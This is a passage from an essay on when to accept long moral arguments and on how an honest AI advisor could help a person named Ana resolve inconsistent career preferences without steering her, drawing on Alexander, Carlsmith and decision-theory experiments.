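Finally, she could refuse to follow the argument. Alexander compares moral philosophers to muggers because they get people to agree to harmless premises and then demand everything they own. He admits that every step towards the Repugnant Conclusion looks right, but says he will stay in World P. He imagines a friendly AI offering him a series of switches, each obviously better than the last. Before accepting the first, he would ask whether the series ended with seagulls pecking out his eyes. If the AI said this would happen at the twenty-eighth switch, he would turn down the first, even though refusing would feel like a sacrifice.

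This attitude, which Alexander calls anti-intellectual, is a sensible precaution against someone who argues much better than you do. You can be more certain that a conclusion is terrible than that you would have noticed a flaw in a long argument for it. His method still relies on the AI, because he can refuse the first switch for the right reason only if the AI tells him the truth about the last one.

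Carlsmith raises the objection that slaveholders could have said the same thing. A person who always trusts her immediate reactions will not discover that some of them are wrong. Alexander's own review traces the movement against slavery to one man, Benjamin Lay. Lay convinced some of his fellow Quakers, who then convinced other people in America and Britain. This couldn't have happened if everyone they spoke to had refused to listen.

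But Carlsmith also sees a difficulty in using this objection against people who deny that there are moral truths independent of our attitudes. They still have to explain what made the slaveholders' attitudes wrong, and why trying to be systematic would have corrected them. Suppose an AI had shown a slaveholder that owning people conflicted with his belief in human equality. He could have become consistent by freeing his slaves or by giving up the belief. The objection gives us a good reason to listen to arguments, but it doesn't show that consistency alone would have improved him.

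It also matters who is harmed when someone refuses to resolve an inconsistency. The slaveholder would have kept his comfortable life by harming people who had no say in it. If Ana declines to sort out her preferences about research and music, she will bear most of the consequences. An advisor therefore has more reason to press an argument when someone's inconsistency harms other people than when Ana wants to be left alone about her career.

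A refusal need not be permanent. According to Carlsmith, Alexander later conceded that he had been doing philosophy like everyone else, and said he would leave this part of population ethics vague until someone found rules that fitted his intuitions better.

### What people do when they see a conflict

Psychologists and economists have studied how people respond to such conflicts, mostly using gambles. Someone might prefer $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with both chances of winning cut by a third, so an axiom called independence requires her to prefer the same prize in both cases. Gustafsson constructs a money pump against people who violate this axiom too.

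In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments for and against a principle of this kind. Most people whose choices violated it stood by those choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck got a different result in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), where people first said which rules they wanted their choices to follow and then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, many changed the choices to fit the rule.

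People may be readier to correct themselves by a rule they have chosen than by one that somebody else recommends. If so, Ana may be willing to change once the AI has got her to endorse transitivity. But people who revise their choices may just be doing what they think the experimenter wants, and an AI that points out a mistake could put similar pressure on her. Much less is also at stake in a gamble for money than in a choice of career, so someone who readily changes her mind about a lottery ticket might feel differently about giving up music.

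### What an honest advisor would disclose

An honest advisor would tell Ana that her preferences form a cycle, and that this is a problem only if she wants them to be transitive. It would explain what she might lose by rejecting transitivity, without implying that traders are likely to exploit her. It would also show her side by side the three preferences she could reverse, with the life that each reversal leads to, and tell her that she could withdraw judgments instead. If it had already taken her through the options in one order, it would tell her which option she would have ended up with in a different order.

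Alexander's question applies to longer arguments. Before asking Ana to accept the first step, the advisor should tell her where the series leads, as far as it knows. If it thinks she should take the research post, it should say so and give its reasons separately, so that she doesn't mistake its opinion for a result of logic. She should also know whether the company that runs the advisor has any interest in her choice.

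Telling Ana that she is talking to a machine would not be enough to limit its influence on her. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The advisor could do more by making the cases for the three lives about equally long, and short enough for her to think about. It should reason with her about her answers, as Lang's advisor would, and let her stop.

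Ana can't easily tell whether her own advisor is steering her, but its developers could find out. They could randomise the order in which it presents options to many users and see whether the order affected what people chose. If it did, an honest advisor would tell Ana that too.

The AI should also show her the cycle in her preferences on Monday rather than the night before her deadline. On Thursday it should ask her about the three lives again, without repeating the arguments. If her answer has changed, she will still have a day to work out why.
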